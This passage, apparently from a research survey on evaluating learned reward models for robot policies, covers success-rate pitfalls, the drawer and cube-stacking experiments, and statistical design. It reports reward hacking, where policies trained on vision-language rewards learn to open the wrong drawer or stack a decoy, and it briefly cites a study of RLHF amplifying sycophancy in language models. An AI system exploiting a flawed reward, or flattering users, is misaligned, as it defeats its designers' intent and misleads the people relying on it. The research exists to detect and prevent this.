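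Thirty people also watched videos from the rescue and kitchen environments, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how well the behaviour matched the user's wishes from 1 to 5. In the kitchen the flat rewards averaged 1.70 and the two-level rewards 4.47. In Rescue World the overall ratings were 3.46 and 4.64. The raters took no part in selecting the rewards, so their ratings don't have the circularity of the alignment rate in the study by Lee and colleagues.

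### Do different rewards lead to the same success rates?

High correlations between success rates can make different rewards look interchangeable. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, trained robot policies inside seven *world models*, which are learned simulators that predict what the camera will see after each action. They used three rewards for each world model:

- The proxy reward came from a network trained on 3,000 trajectories from the original simulator.
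- The VLM reward came from a vision-language model without further training.
- The similarity reward compared the predicted picture with a picture of the goal.

They then measured how often the trained policies succeeded at pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle in the original simulator. Across the seven world models and both tasks, success rates under the proxy and similarity rewards had a rank correlation of 0.96. Success rates under the VLM reward had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those under each of the other two rewards.

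These correlations suggest that if a world model works well with one reward, it tends to work well with another. They don't imply that the rewards are equally good, because adding 10 points to every success rate under one reward would leave all the correlations unchanged. On the bell task, average success was 63% with the proxy reward, 61% with the similarity reward and 58% with the VLM reward. For one world model, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, success was 67% with the proxy reward and 54% with the VLM reward.

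Much of the agreement on the bottle task also comes from two world models that did best under all three rewards. Among the other five, the rank correlation between the proxy and VLM results is only 0.10, but their success rates are close, so their order may be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues caution that the correlations describe results after training and do not measure the accuracy of the rewards. The rewards may share a bias, and pooling two tasks can mix differences between tasks with differences between world models. Each combination had only one training run, and the reported result is the best success rate at any checkpoint, so a reward that led to steady improvement would look the same as one that led to a brief peak and then a decline.

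### When completion is all the user wants

Differences that the success rate doesn't measure may not matter. If a user's package contains laundry and only has to reach the goal, throwing it may be as good as pushing it, and faster. For that user, Eureka's higher success rate on HumanoidBench is a reason to prefer it to the Reward Design Agent, whatever their alignment rates are.

For other qualities, whether more or less is better often varies. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) scores successful trajectories for speed and smoothness, but notes that the preferred direction depends on the task. Its main experiments target fast execution, while another targets slow execution. A researcher who reports a dozen such measures can usually find one on which a new reward looks better, so it matters whether the user cares about that measure.

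Success is also often the clearest way to tell policies apart. In the RoboEval experiments, Wang and colleagues divided each measure's standard deviation across policies by its average. This ratio was highest for the success rate, at 1.0 or more in every condition. On the box-packing task, for example, the six success rates were 0%, 2%, 4%, 12%, 48% and 54%. The spread is large because two policies often worked and four rarely did. The success rate doesn't help to choose between the best two, which differed mainly in their movements. Success is therefore a sensible first comparison, and the other measures become useful once several policies succeed about equally often.

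A completion test is enough for an instruction that describes only an outcome, such as "Bring the package to the goal". It misses part of an instruction such as "Maintain contact, and push it to the goal location", which also describes how the task should be done.

A yes-or-no test also takes few resources to run and applies the same rule to every episode. The vision-language judge in the study by Lee and colleagues gave full marks to a robot that never put the ball in the basket. The success rate of 0 was more accurate for a user who only wanted the ball in the basket.

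## Can the success rate rise while the policy learns the wrong thing?

A success rate puts all failures in one category, so it can rise while the failures that remain get worse. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a vision-language model as the reward. After training, the robot opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often, by about the same amount. The reward model had looked accurate before training.

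### RoboReward and Robometer

Luo and colleagues used two VLMs that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge videos of robots. The first, from *RoboReward*, compares a video with an instruction and gives a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most recorded robot episodes are successes, so *RoboReward* created examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out. The 8-billion-parameter version, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error of 22 VLMs on a benchmark with human-checked scores. In a simulated test, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained on it. On a real robot, training with RoboReward-8B raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards.

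The second model comes from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Its training data include over a million trajectories, many of them failures, from 21 kinds of robot. For each frame of a video, Robometer estimates the robot's progress and the probability that the task is complete. Its training also included videos paired with the instruction for a different task, with a target progress of zero. When Liang and colleagues used both models to train a real robot arm on a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. They attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which training then reinforced.

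Both papers support their reward models with the accuracy of the scores and the success rate of the trained policies. Luo and colleagues show that a reward can do well on both measures and still teach the robot to act on the wrong object.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

In the drawer task, an episode is a *success* if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed episode is a *wrong-object failure* if the robot pulls the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 mm further. The remaining episodes are *other failures*, and in most of them the robot makes little progress. Episodes are classified from the simulator's record of the drawers, so errors in the reward model can't affect the classification.

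The policy is a *diffusion policy*, which takes several steps to turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. It first learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 episodes on Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of each episode. As a control, they trained the same policy on true completion, which is how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a share of 54 mm. They tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds.

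The initial policy had a success rate of 17.2% and a wrong-object rate of 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Training reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

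The published recipe adds a reward for progress at every step until Robometer detects a success. In a related drawer experiment, the detector reported success in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of actual successes.

The 1.6-point increase in wrong-object failures under true completion is within the margin of error, but the increases under the learned rewards are well outside it. Luo and colleagues later added three runs each for Robometer and true completion. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs, and never by more than 4.1 points in the eight true-completion runs. The starting policy, task and learning algorithm were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

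Some successful episodes also included an unwanted movement. Over the eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, but 5.1 of those points came from episodes in which the robot also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. With true completion as the reward, such episodes accounted for 3.7 points of a 14.5-point rise.

A second starting policy had already had some training on both reward models. Across five Robometer runs from this policy, 302 episodes changed from failures of other kinds to successes, and 189 changed from failures of other kinds to wrong-object failures. Far fewer moved between success and wrong-object failure, with 45 going one way and 50 the other. Training had mainly taught the robot to open a drawer, but had not reliably taught it which one.

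Luo and colleagues also ran policies from the first starting point on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The rise in success with Robometer could be due to chance, so the hardware trials are better evidence that wrong-object failures increased than that success did.

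### Why the accuracy check passes

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the initial policy's episodes, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone, which is barely better than guessing.

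The overall figure is a weighted average:

A = λ · A_W + (1 − λ) · A_N

where A_W is the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures, A_N the AUROC against other failures, and λ the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Failures made up 82.8% of the initial episodes and wrong-object failures 14.1%, so λ is 14.1/82.8 = 0.17. Solving for A_N gives

A_N = (0.850 − 0.17 × 0.539) / 0.83 ≈ 0.91

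Robometer is thus very good at distinguishing successes from episodes in which little happens, which make up 83% of the failures. Even if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success (A_W = 0), the overall AUROC would still be 0.76.

The second starting policy came closer to this extreme. Over 20,992 episodes from that policy and others trained from it, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but against wrong-object failures it was only 0.372. Robometer therefore usually scored episodes with the wrong drawer higher than successful ones. Of the 16 episodes with the highest scores, 13 were wrong-object failures.

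To find out what the score depended on, Luo and colleagues kept the videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", episodes where the robot opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and those where it opened the top drawer without completing the original task averaged 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depended on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named, and RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

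In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a benchmark of 35 other tasks. Robometer gave a success a higher score than a failure in 81% of pairs. But when they changed the object named in the instruction, it gave the correct instruction a higher score than the altered one only 54% of the time, compared with 85% when they changed the action.

The training data may be the cause. An instruction from another task often differs from the right one in several ways, so a model can learn to reject it without attending to the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes how to make such examples by editing images so that the gripper approaches or holds the wrong object. This may not be enough, because preview versions of that model gave the correct and the altered object the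 same score in more than half of the cases Liu and colleagues tested.

### Which outcomes become more frequent

Poor separation between right and wrong drawers doesn't by itself explain why both outcomes increased. Luo and colleagues explain this with *KL-regularised* optimisation, an idealised form of fine-tuning that balances reward against distance from the initial policy. It looks for the policy π that maximises

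E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r] is the expected reward under π, and π₀ is the initial policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the trajectories τ that π produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) give the proof. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is fixed, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

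A rule for the growth of each outcome follows in three steps:

1. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories with outcome c gives its new frequency, which is the old frequency times M_c/M. M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial trajectories with that outcome, and M is the average over all initial trajectories.
2. Under weak optimisation β is large, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The ratio M_c/M is then close to 1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all)/β.
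3. The outcome therefore becomes more frequent, at first, exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean, the same comparison as in the policy-gradient formula.

On the initial policy's episodes, Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so other failures must have averaged about 0.18. Successes and wrong-object failures exceed the overall mean by 0.32 and 0.29, so their shares of episodes should grow at nearly the same relative rate. If β is 1 and every episode gets its category's mean reward, successes rise from 17% to 23%, wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 18%, and other failures fall from 69% to 58%.

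This can happen if opening any drawer scores much higher than opening none, even if the reward model doesn't prefer the wrong drawer. The many low-scoring failures raise the AUROC, which makes the reward look accurate, but they also lower the mean, which allows wrong-object failures to become more common.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same rule for language models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, it compares the average reward of 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average on 30% to 40% of prompts. Under best-of-N sampling, agreement became more common on those prompts as N grew and less common on the others, as the rule predicts.

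For the drawer, the rule predicts the direction of changes better than their size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial episodes by exp(r/β), choosing β to match the measured gain in reward. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only change how common existing behaviour is, whereas training can also create new behaviour.

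### When stronger optimisation lowers success

Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter more than the means, as in the earlier example with 100 positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of episodes are successes with a reward of 0.65 and 65% are other failures with a reward of 0.15. The remaining 15% are wrong-object failures, of which a third get 0.90 and the rest 0.45. Their mean is 0.60, which is below that of the successes. The formula for π* then gives these frequencies:

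| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 53% |
| 5 | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| 10 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 97% | 0% |

At first, both successes and wrong-object failures replace other failures. Once few other failures are left, the wrong-object episodes with the highest reward replace the successes too. Someone who monitors only the success rate would not notice the problem until the later rows.

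Luo and colleagues observed the later stage in a more restricted version of the drawer experiment, where they kept the policy fixed and trained only the choice of which of 24 noise sequences to feed into it. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 episodes, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an even plainer case: the reward from a VLM rose during training on an assembly task, but the policy never completed it. A success rate is enough to detect failures of this kind.

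### Predictions for the stacking task

In the second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, which is either blue or almost the same red, stands nearby. Stacking the decoy counts as a "wrong object" failure, and stacking neither cube counts as an "other" failure.

The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the two cubes swapped places, it tended to stack whichever cube was now in the position it usually chose. A change in this tendency turns stacks of the decoy into stacks of the target, or the reverse, so the relevant comparison is between the mean rewards of decoy stacks and target stacks, and the overall mean doesn't matter.

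Robometer also had a preference for position. With the near-red decoy, it gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. Luo and colleagues predicted the results for three arrangements before training:

- With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, decoy stacks should increase. They rose from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them.
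- With these two cubes swapped, decoy stacks should not increase. They fell from 18% to 0%, and success rose to 88%.
- With the target first and a decoy that was near-red in half of the episodes and blue in the other half, they should not increase either, because Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low. They fell from 18% to 0%, and success rose to 84%.

The first two arrangements differ only in the positions of the cubes, but the same reward model produced a very good policy in one and a very bad one in the other. An accuracy score averaged over both would not have predicted this difference.

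### Checking a reward before training

The growth rule leads to a check that requires no training. A researcher runs the initial policy, labels each episode with its outcome and scores it with the candidate reward. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the episodes they compete with, training will probably make them more frequent. In these experiments the check took between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 in one training run. The table shows the results for the original reward models.

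| Task | Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean to compare it with | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
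| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

The check gave the right direction in all seven cases, although Luo and colleagues applied it only after training for the two drawer policies trained on Robometer's success estimate. It doesn't predict the size of the effect. With Robometer, the gap between the means was larger for the second starting policy than for the first (0.36 against 0.29), but wrong-object failures rose less (3.8 points against 10.9).

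The choice of comparison also matters. In the second stacking arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all episodes 0.34. Comparing decoy stacks with the overall mean, as in the drawer task, would have led to a prediction that they would increase, but they disappeared. A user of the check therefore has to know how the policy chooses between outcomes. Someone must also have thought of the wrong-object category beforehand and be able to label it, from the simulator's records or by watching videos.

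### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Stopping training earlier does not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures were already increasing at the first checkpoint. Luo and colleagues instead changed the pictures that Robometer scores. After each simulated episode, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer with the same instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction did not name it, the new pictures show that drawer as it was at the start, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

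This lowered the mean reward for wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, so the check predicted no increase in these failures. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. In the first stacking arrangement, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the policies trained this way had a wrong-object rate of 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, while the success rates were about the same.

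Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the benefit must come from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The method needs no outcome labels, only a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene. It also assumes that the instruction names every object that should move, so an instruction such as "Clear the table" would need a different treatment.

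### How far the results extend

The full training experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward. The hardware trials cover only the drawer, with three trained policies per reward. Both simulated tasks place a tempting wrong object close to the right one, and the initial policies succeeded in only about a fifth of episodes. The effect would likely be smaller for a policy that rarely touches the wrong object or rarely fails by doing too little.

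Wrong-object failures also occur outside these two tasks. *InstructMove* (2026) examined 18 cases in which π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, failed to reach the object named in an instruction. In 15 of them, the robot lifted a distractor that resembled the target, for example in colour or shape. Reward models can also give high rewards to other kinds of bad behaviour that look like progress. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three other reward models on a video in which a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that the instruction said to avoid. All three gave high rewards. Whether training would make such collisions more frequent depends on how their rewards compare with those for the policy's other attempts, which this test did not measure.

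Liang and colleagues report the opposite effect in their own experiment on a real robot arm, where training with Robometer taught the policy to avoid moving the wrong object. The growth rule is consistent with both results. Training with Robometer also eliminated wrong-object failures in the second stacking arrangement, because successful attempts scored higher than those failures.

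## How should an experiment be designed so that a difference between rewards would show?

When two learned rewards train policies of different quality, the cause may be the rewards, the learning algorithm or chance. If the policies look equally good, the experiment may have been too small, or its measure too coarse, to detect a real difference. Comparing the mean rewards of different outcomes, as in the previous section, can rule out some bad rewards before training. The researcher has to train policies to compare the remaining rewards, and the design of the experiment determines which explanations the results can rule out.

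### Telling a bad reward from a failed optimiser

A researcher should first freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it, and score the same test episodes with both the learned and ground-truth rewards. The two returns can form four patterns when plotted against training time.

| Learned return | Ground-truth return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The reward works so far, though the ground-truth return may still fall with more training |
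| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The optimiser works, but the reward favours the wrong behaviour |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | The optimiser failed, training was too short, or the reward gave too little guidance |
| Stays flat | Rises | The learned return rises too little to see on the plot, or the gain is luck |

The narrow reward in the earlier package example could produce the last pattern, because it rises by only 0.03 when the robot learns to push the package instead of leaving it.

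In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a simulated robot arm that had to push two objects to a goal area. The user wanted it to push them together, not one at a time. One of the rewards was a neural network trained on 150 rankings of videos. After 350 rounds of policy training with this reward, the optimiser had raised the policy's learned reward to a high level, but the policy's true success rate was still close to zero.

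A control policy trained on the ground-truth reward, with the same algorithm and budget, supports this reading. It succeeded about 70% of the time, so the task was learnable. All the policies received the true positions of the objects instead of camera images, so they differed only in their reward. The policy trained on RAPL, the reward Tian and colleagues designed, did about as well as the control, while none of the other learned rewards led to much more than 10% success.

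The rank correlation between the learned reward and the ground truth was 0.59 for RAPL, 0.38 for the network trained directly on rankings, and between −0.10 and 0.19 for rewards based on general-purpose image models. Nearly all of the gain in success accompanied the rise in correlation from 0.38 to 0.59, with little or no visible gain between about 0 and 0.38.

A control trained on the true reward is less informative when it fails too, as on the hardest BabyAI task in Sapora and colleagues' work. If the true reward is sparse, adding potential-based shaping can make a better control.

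If the control succeeds, the researcher can score it with the learned reward. Suppose the policy trained on the learned reward scores 80. If the control scores only 60, the learned reward gives the wrong behaviour a higher score than the right one, and a better optimiser wouldn't help. If the control scores 100, the optimiser failed to find a policy with a higher learned return. The algorithm may be at fault, or the reward may be accurate but hard to learn from. The researcher can then continue training the control on the learned reward. If its behaviour stays good, that suggests the difficulty lies in reaching that behaviour from scratch.

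### How many episodes are enough?

A success rate p measured over n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 episodes and a rate of 50%, this is 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 72%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, gives a margin of about 30 points in either direction for ten episodes. Readers can't work out the margin without knowing the number of trials, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that only 70 of 113 papers stated how many real-world trials their main result was based on.

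To compare two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of episodes needed for each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 384 episodes per policy. For 60% against 70% the formula gives 353, close to the 356 in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

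*RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences of less than 10 points. By the formula, 100 episodes per policy would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more on a single task near 50% success, so the recommendation is too low for comparing two rewards on one task.

For a graded measure, such as return or distance to the goal, the corresponding number is

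n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the policies' averages, divided by the standard deviation across episodes. A difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 episodes per policy. Grading alone doesn't bring this saving, because the difference between 50% and 60% success is only 0.2 standard deviations, and a graded difference of the same relative size would take 392 episodes. A graded measure saves effort when the better reward changes something that the success test ignores or records only coarsely.

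*Beyond Binary Success* compares two robot policies on five simulated tasks, with up to 200 episodes per policy and task. The most efficient test of yes-or-no success took 1,280 episodes in total, while a test of partial progress took 598.

Both tests were sequential, so the researcher could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test would produce too many false alarms. The new test in *Beyond Binary Success* avoids this by keeping a running score:

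1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each pair of episodes, the test multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀). Here r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and the old policy, each between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier episodes.
3. The test declares the new policy better if the score reaches 20.

If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, the score would rise to 25.6 if only the new policy succeeded in each of the first eight pairs.

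Starting both policies from the same positions can also reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose only the new policy succeeds from 15% of the starting positions, only the old one succeeds from 5%, and both succeed or both fail from the rest. The difference is again 10 points, but detecting it takes only about 149 pairs of episodes, because the positions where the policies agree add no noise.

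The researcher should also choose the main measure in advance. If there are 12 independent measures and no real difference on any of them, testing each at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Why training runs must be repeated

Running more episodes makes the estimate for one trained policy more precise, but another training run on the same reward may produce a better or worse policy. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) expresses this in a formula:

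p(success | data) = ∫ p(success | w) p(w | data) dw

where w stands for the parameters of the trained policy. The first factor under the integral is the success rate of one policy, and the second describes how policies vary between training runs. The paper states openly that its confidence intervals cover only the first factor, because repeating the training would be very expensive.

For m training runs with n test episodes each, the standard error of the average success rate is

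√(σ²_runs/m + σ²_episodes/(mn))

where σ_runs is the standard deviation of the true success rate between runs and σ_episodes is the standard deviation of results within a run. Suppose that the average success rate is 50% and that σ_runs is 15 points.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 7.0 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.7 points |
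| 20 | 25 | 4.0 points |

With five training runs, using ten times as many episodes barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 runs nearly halves it. In this example, distinguishing 50% from 60% would take about 35 training runs per reward, even with unlimited episodes.

Muslimani and colleagues used human preferences to learn rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, with two loss functions. For each loss, they learned ten rewards, trained policies on them, and tested the policies over 250 episodes. The policies landed on the target an average of 70% of the time with the team's own TAC-based loss and 50% with the standard cross-entropy loss.

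The researchers correctly treated each learned reward as one observation, and this difference was not significant (p = 0.29). It would have been nearly five standard errors if all 250 episodes had been independent. The standard error they report for the cross-entropy loss, 17 points, is about the largest possible for ten runs averaging 50%, so about half of those rewards must have led to success almost every time and the others almost never. With this much variation, reliably detecting a 20-point difference would take roughly 80 learned rewards per loss.

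Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to calculate how many training runs a comparison needs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, say that common practice still leads to weak statistical evidence. *Physical AI* repeats the advice to report confidence intervals and robust averages, such as the mean of the middle half of the results. It also warns that trials on a real robot may not be independent if they share a set-up or an operator. When runs tend to either succeed or fail completely, as with Lunar Lander, the researcher should also show every run, because the average can be 50% when no single run is near 50%.

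### Repeating the generation of the reward

Rewards that a language model writes from the same instruction also vary. Cardenoso and Caarls measured this for LEARN-Opt, their system in which language models write both the rewards and the measures for choosing between them. They ran the whole search ten times for each of five tasks, then trained policies on each final reward with the random seed from the search and with four new seeds. The table gives results for the new seeds on three of the tasks, where higher is better.

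| Task and measure | Simulator's default reward | LEARN-Opt, average of ten rewards | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On all five tasks, the average generated reward did worse than the default, though the best of ten often did better. A paper that reported only the best search would mislead users about what to expect from a single search. The rewards came from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, so a stronger model might give steadier results.

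The best of ten rewards also benefits from luck. On the cabinet task, its four training runs had a standard deviation of 0.35, as did the runs with the default reward. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.25, which is larger than the difference of 0.16. Even if all ten rewards were equally good, with this much noise the highest of their ten averages would be expected to exceed their true value by about 0.27. To remove this advantage, the researcher should train the chosen reward again on fresh seeds and report only those runs.

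The seed used in the search causes a similar problem. On the cabinet task, the ten rewards averaged 0.36 with that seed and 0.15 with the new ones. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that the drop doesn't matter to someone who needs one good policy and can keep the one from the search. But a claim about a reward's quality should rest on the results from the new seeds.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) has language models set up a robot's learning problem and counts each complete cycle of generation and training as one trial. With ten trials per task, five successes give a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. The interval is wide, but it reflects the variation that a user of the method would see.

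### What to report besides the success rate

Anyone reporting a similarity score should name the reward used as ground truth, since that reward may itself be flawed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a reward from Eureka that had a correlation of −0.26 with the reward written by human experts. The policy trained on the Eureka reward still scored 1.45, on a scale where the policy trained on the human reward scores 1.

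Researchers should measure similarity on a fixed set of behaviour, so that the scores of different rewards are comparable, and also on what the trained policies do. But if a policy does almost the same thing every time, its episodes vary too little for a meaningful correlation. One solution is to pool episodes from the untrained policy, the control and every trained policy, at several stages of training, and score all the rewards on this pool.

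An evaluation of the policy should report at least a graded return and a count of each kind of failure alongside the success rate. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend complementing the success rate with several other measures, analysing the results statistically, stating the test conditions precisely and describing how the robot fails. The drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues show why describing failures matters, since the robot's successes and its wrong-drawer failures increased together.

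Results in a changed environment also matter, because a reward may do well in one setting by luck. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of features. In one example, a robot drives to a goal, and the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true weights.

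| Weights on length and smoothness | Cosine similarity | Regret with the first goal | Regret with the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The two estimates have the same similarity score, but the one that is better for the first goal is worse for the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that a similarity score puts no limit on the possible loss of reward unless the match is perfect.

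They then compared random pairs of weights in three planning problems: navigating around people, driving on a road and serving drinks. The average correlation between the similarity of the weights and the reward collected was 0.41 to 0.45. The reward collected in one setting predicted the reward in others well for serving drinks, with an average correlation of 0.80, but poorly for navigating and driving, with 0.44 and 0.48. For driving, the ranking of the estimates carried over better, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

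The robots in this study planned their paths directly, so failures of reinforcement learning can't explain the weak correlations. But the weights were random, and a learning method might produce weights closer to the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing each reward in several settings, perhaps including some chosen to be especially difficult for it.

### Reporting prediction, selection and policy success separately

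A reward model can predict quality poorly and still be useful for choosing training data. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured prediction, selection and policy success separately. Their video model generates a video of what would happen if a robot carried out each of five short action sequences, one of which is the existing training example. A reward model scores the videos, and a sequence that scores higher than the existing example may replace it. A policy then learns to imitate the real recordings of the chosen sequences.

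The reward model ordered 58% of pairs correctly and found the best of the five sequences in 33% of cases. When the researchers trained and tested it on videos of the real outcomes instead, it found the best sequence in 51% of cases, which means much of the error came from the imagined videos.

Kong and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples. One kept all the existing examples, and another always took the sequence with the highest predicted score. Their method replaced an example only if the predicted gain was large enough and a second model estimated a low risk that the score was inflated. They evaluated the selection methods on 384 test situations and trained the policies on 800 other examples.

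| | Existing examples | Highest predicted score | With the additional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples replaced | 0 | 310 | 111 |
| Replacements worse than the original | 0 | 219 | 59 |
| Average quality of the chosen examples | 0.444 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Success rate of the trained policy | 73.25% | 74.23% | 76.25% |

Most of the replacements with the highest predicted score were worse than the originals, but average quality still rose, because the improvements were larger than the losses. The additional checks raised policy success by another two points without changing average quality, so an experiment that measured only average quality would not have shown this benefit.

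Each success rate is an average over three training runs with 2,000 episodes each, and the runs differed little. But all three runs used the same chosen examples, so the results don't show how much the success rates would change with a newly trained reward model. The policies also learned by imitation, so the results don't show how well they would have done under reinforcement learning.

On a real robot, the researchers used the reward model to choose from 60 sets of five recorded attempts. With the additional checks, the number of chosen attempts that completed the task rose only from 45 to 47, but the number that did so without collisions, unnecessary recoveries or contact with the wrong object rose from 35 to 42. The sample is small, but the completion rate alone would not have shown most of the apparent improvement.

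### Can a similarity score help people choose a reward?

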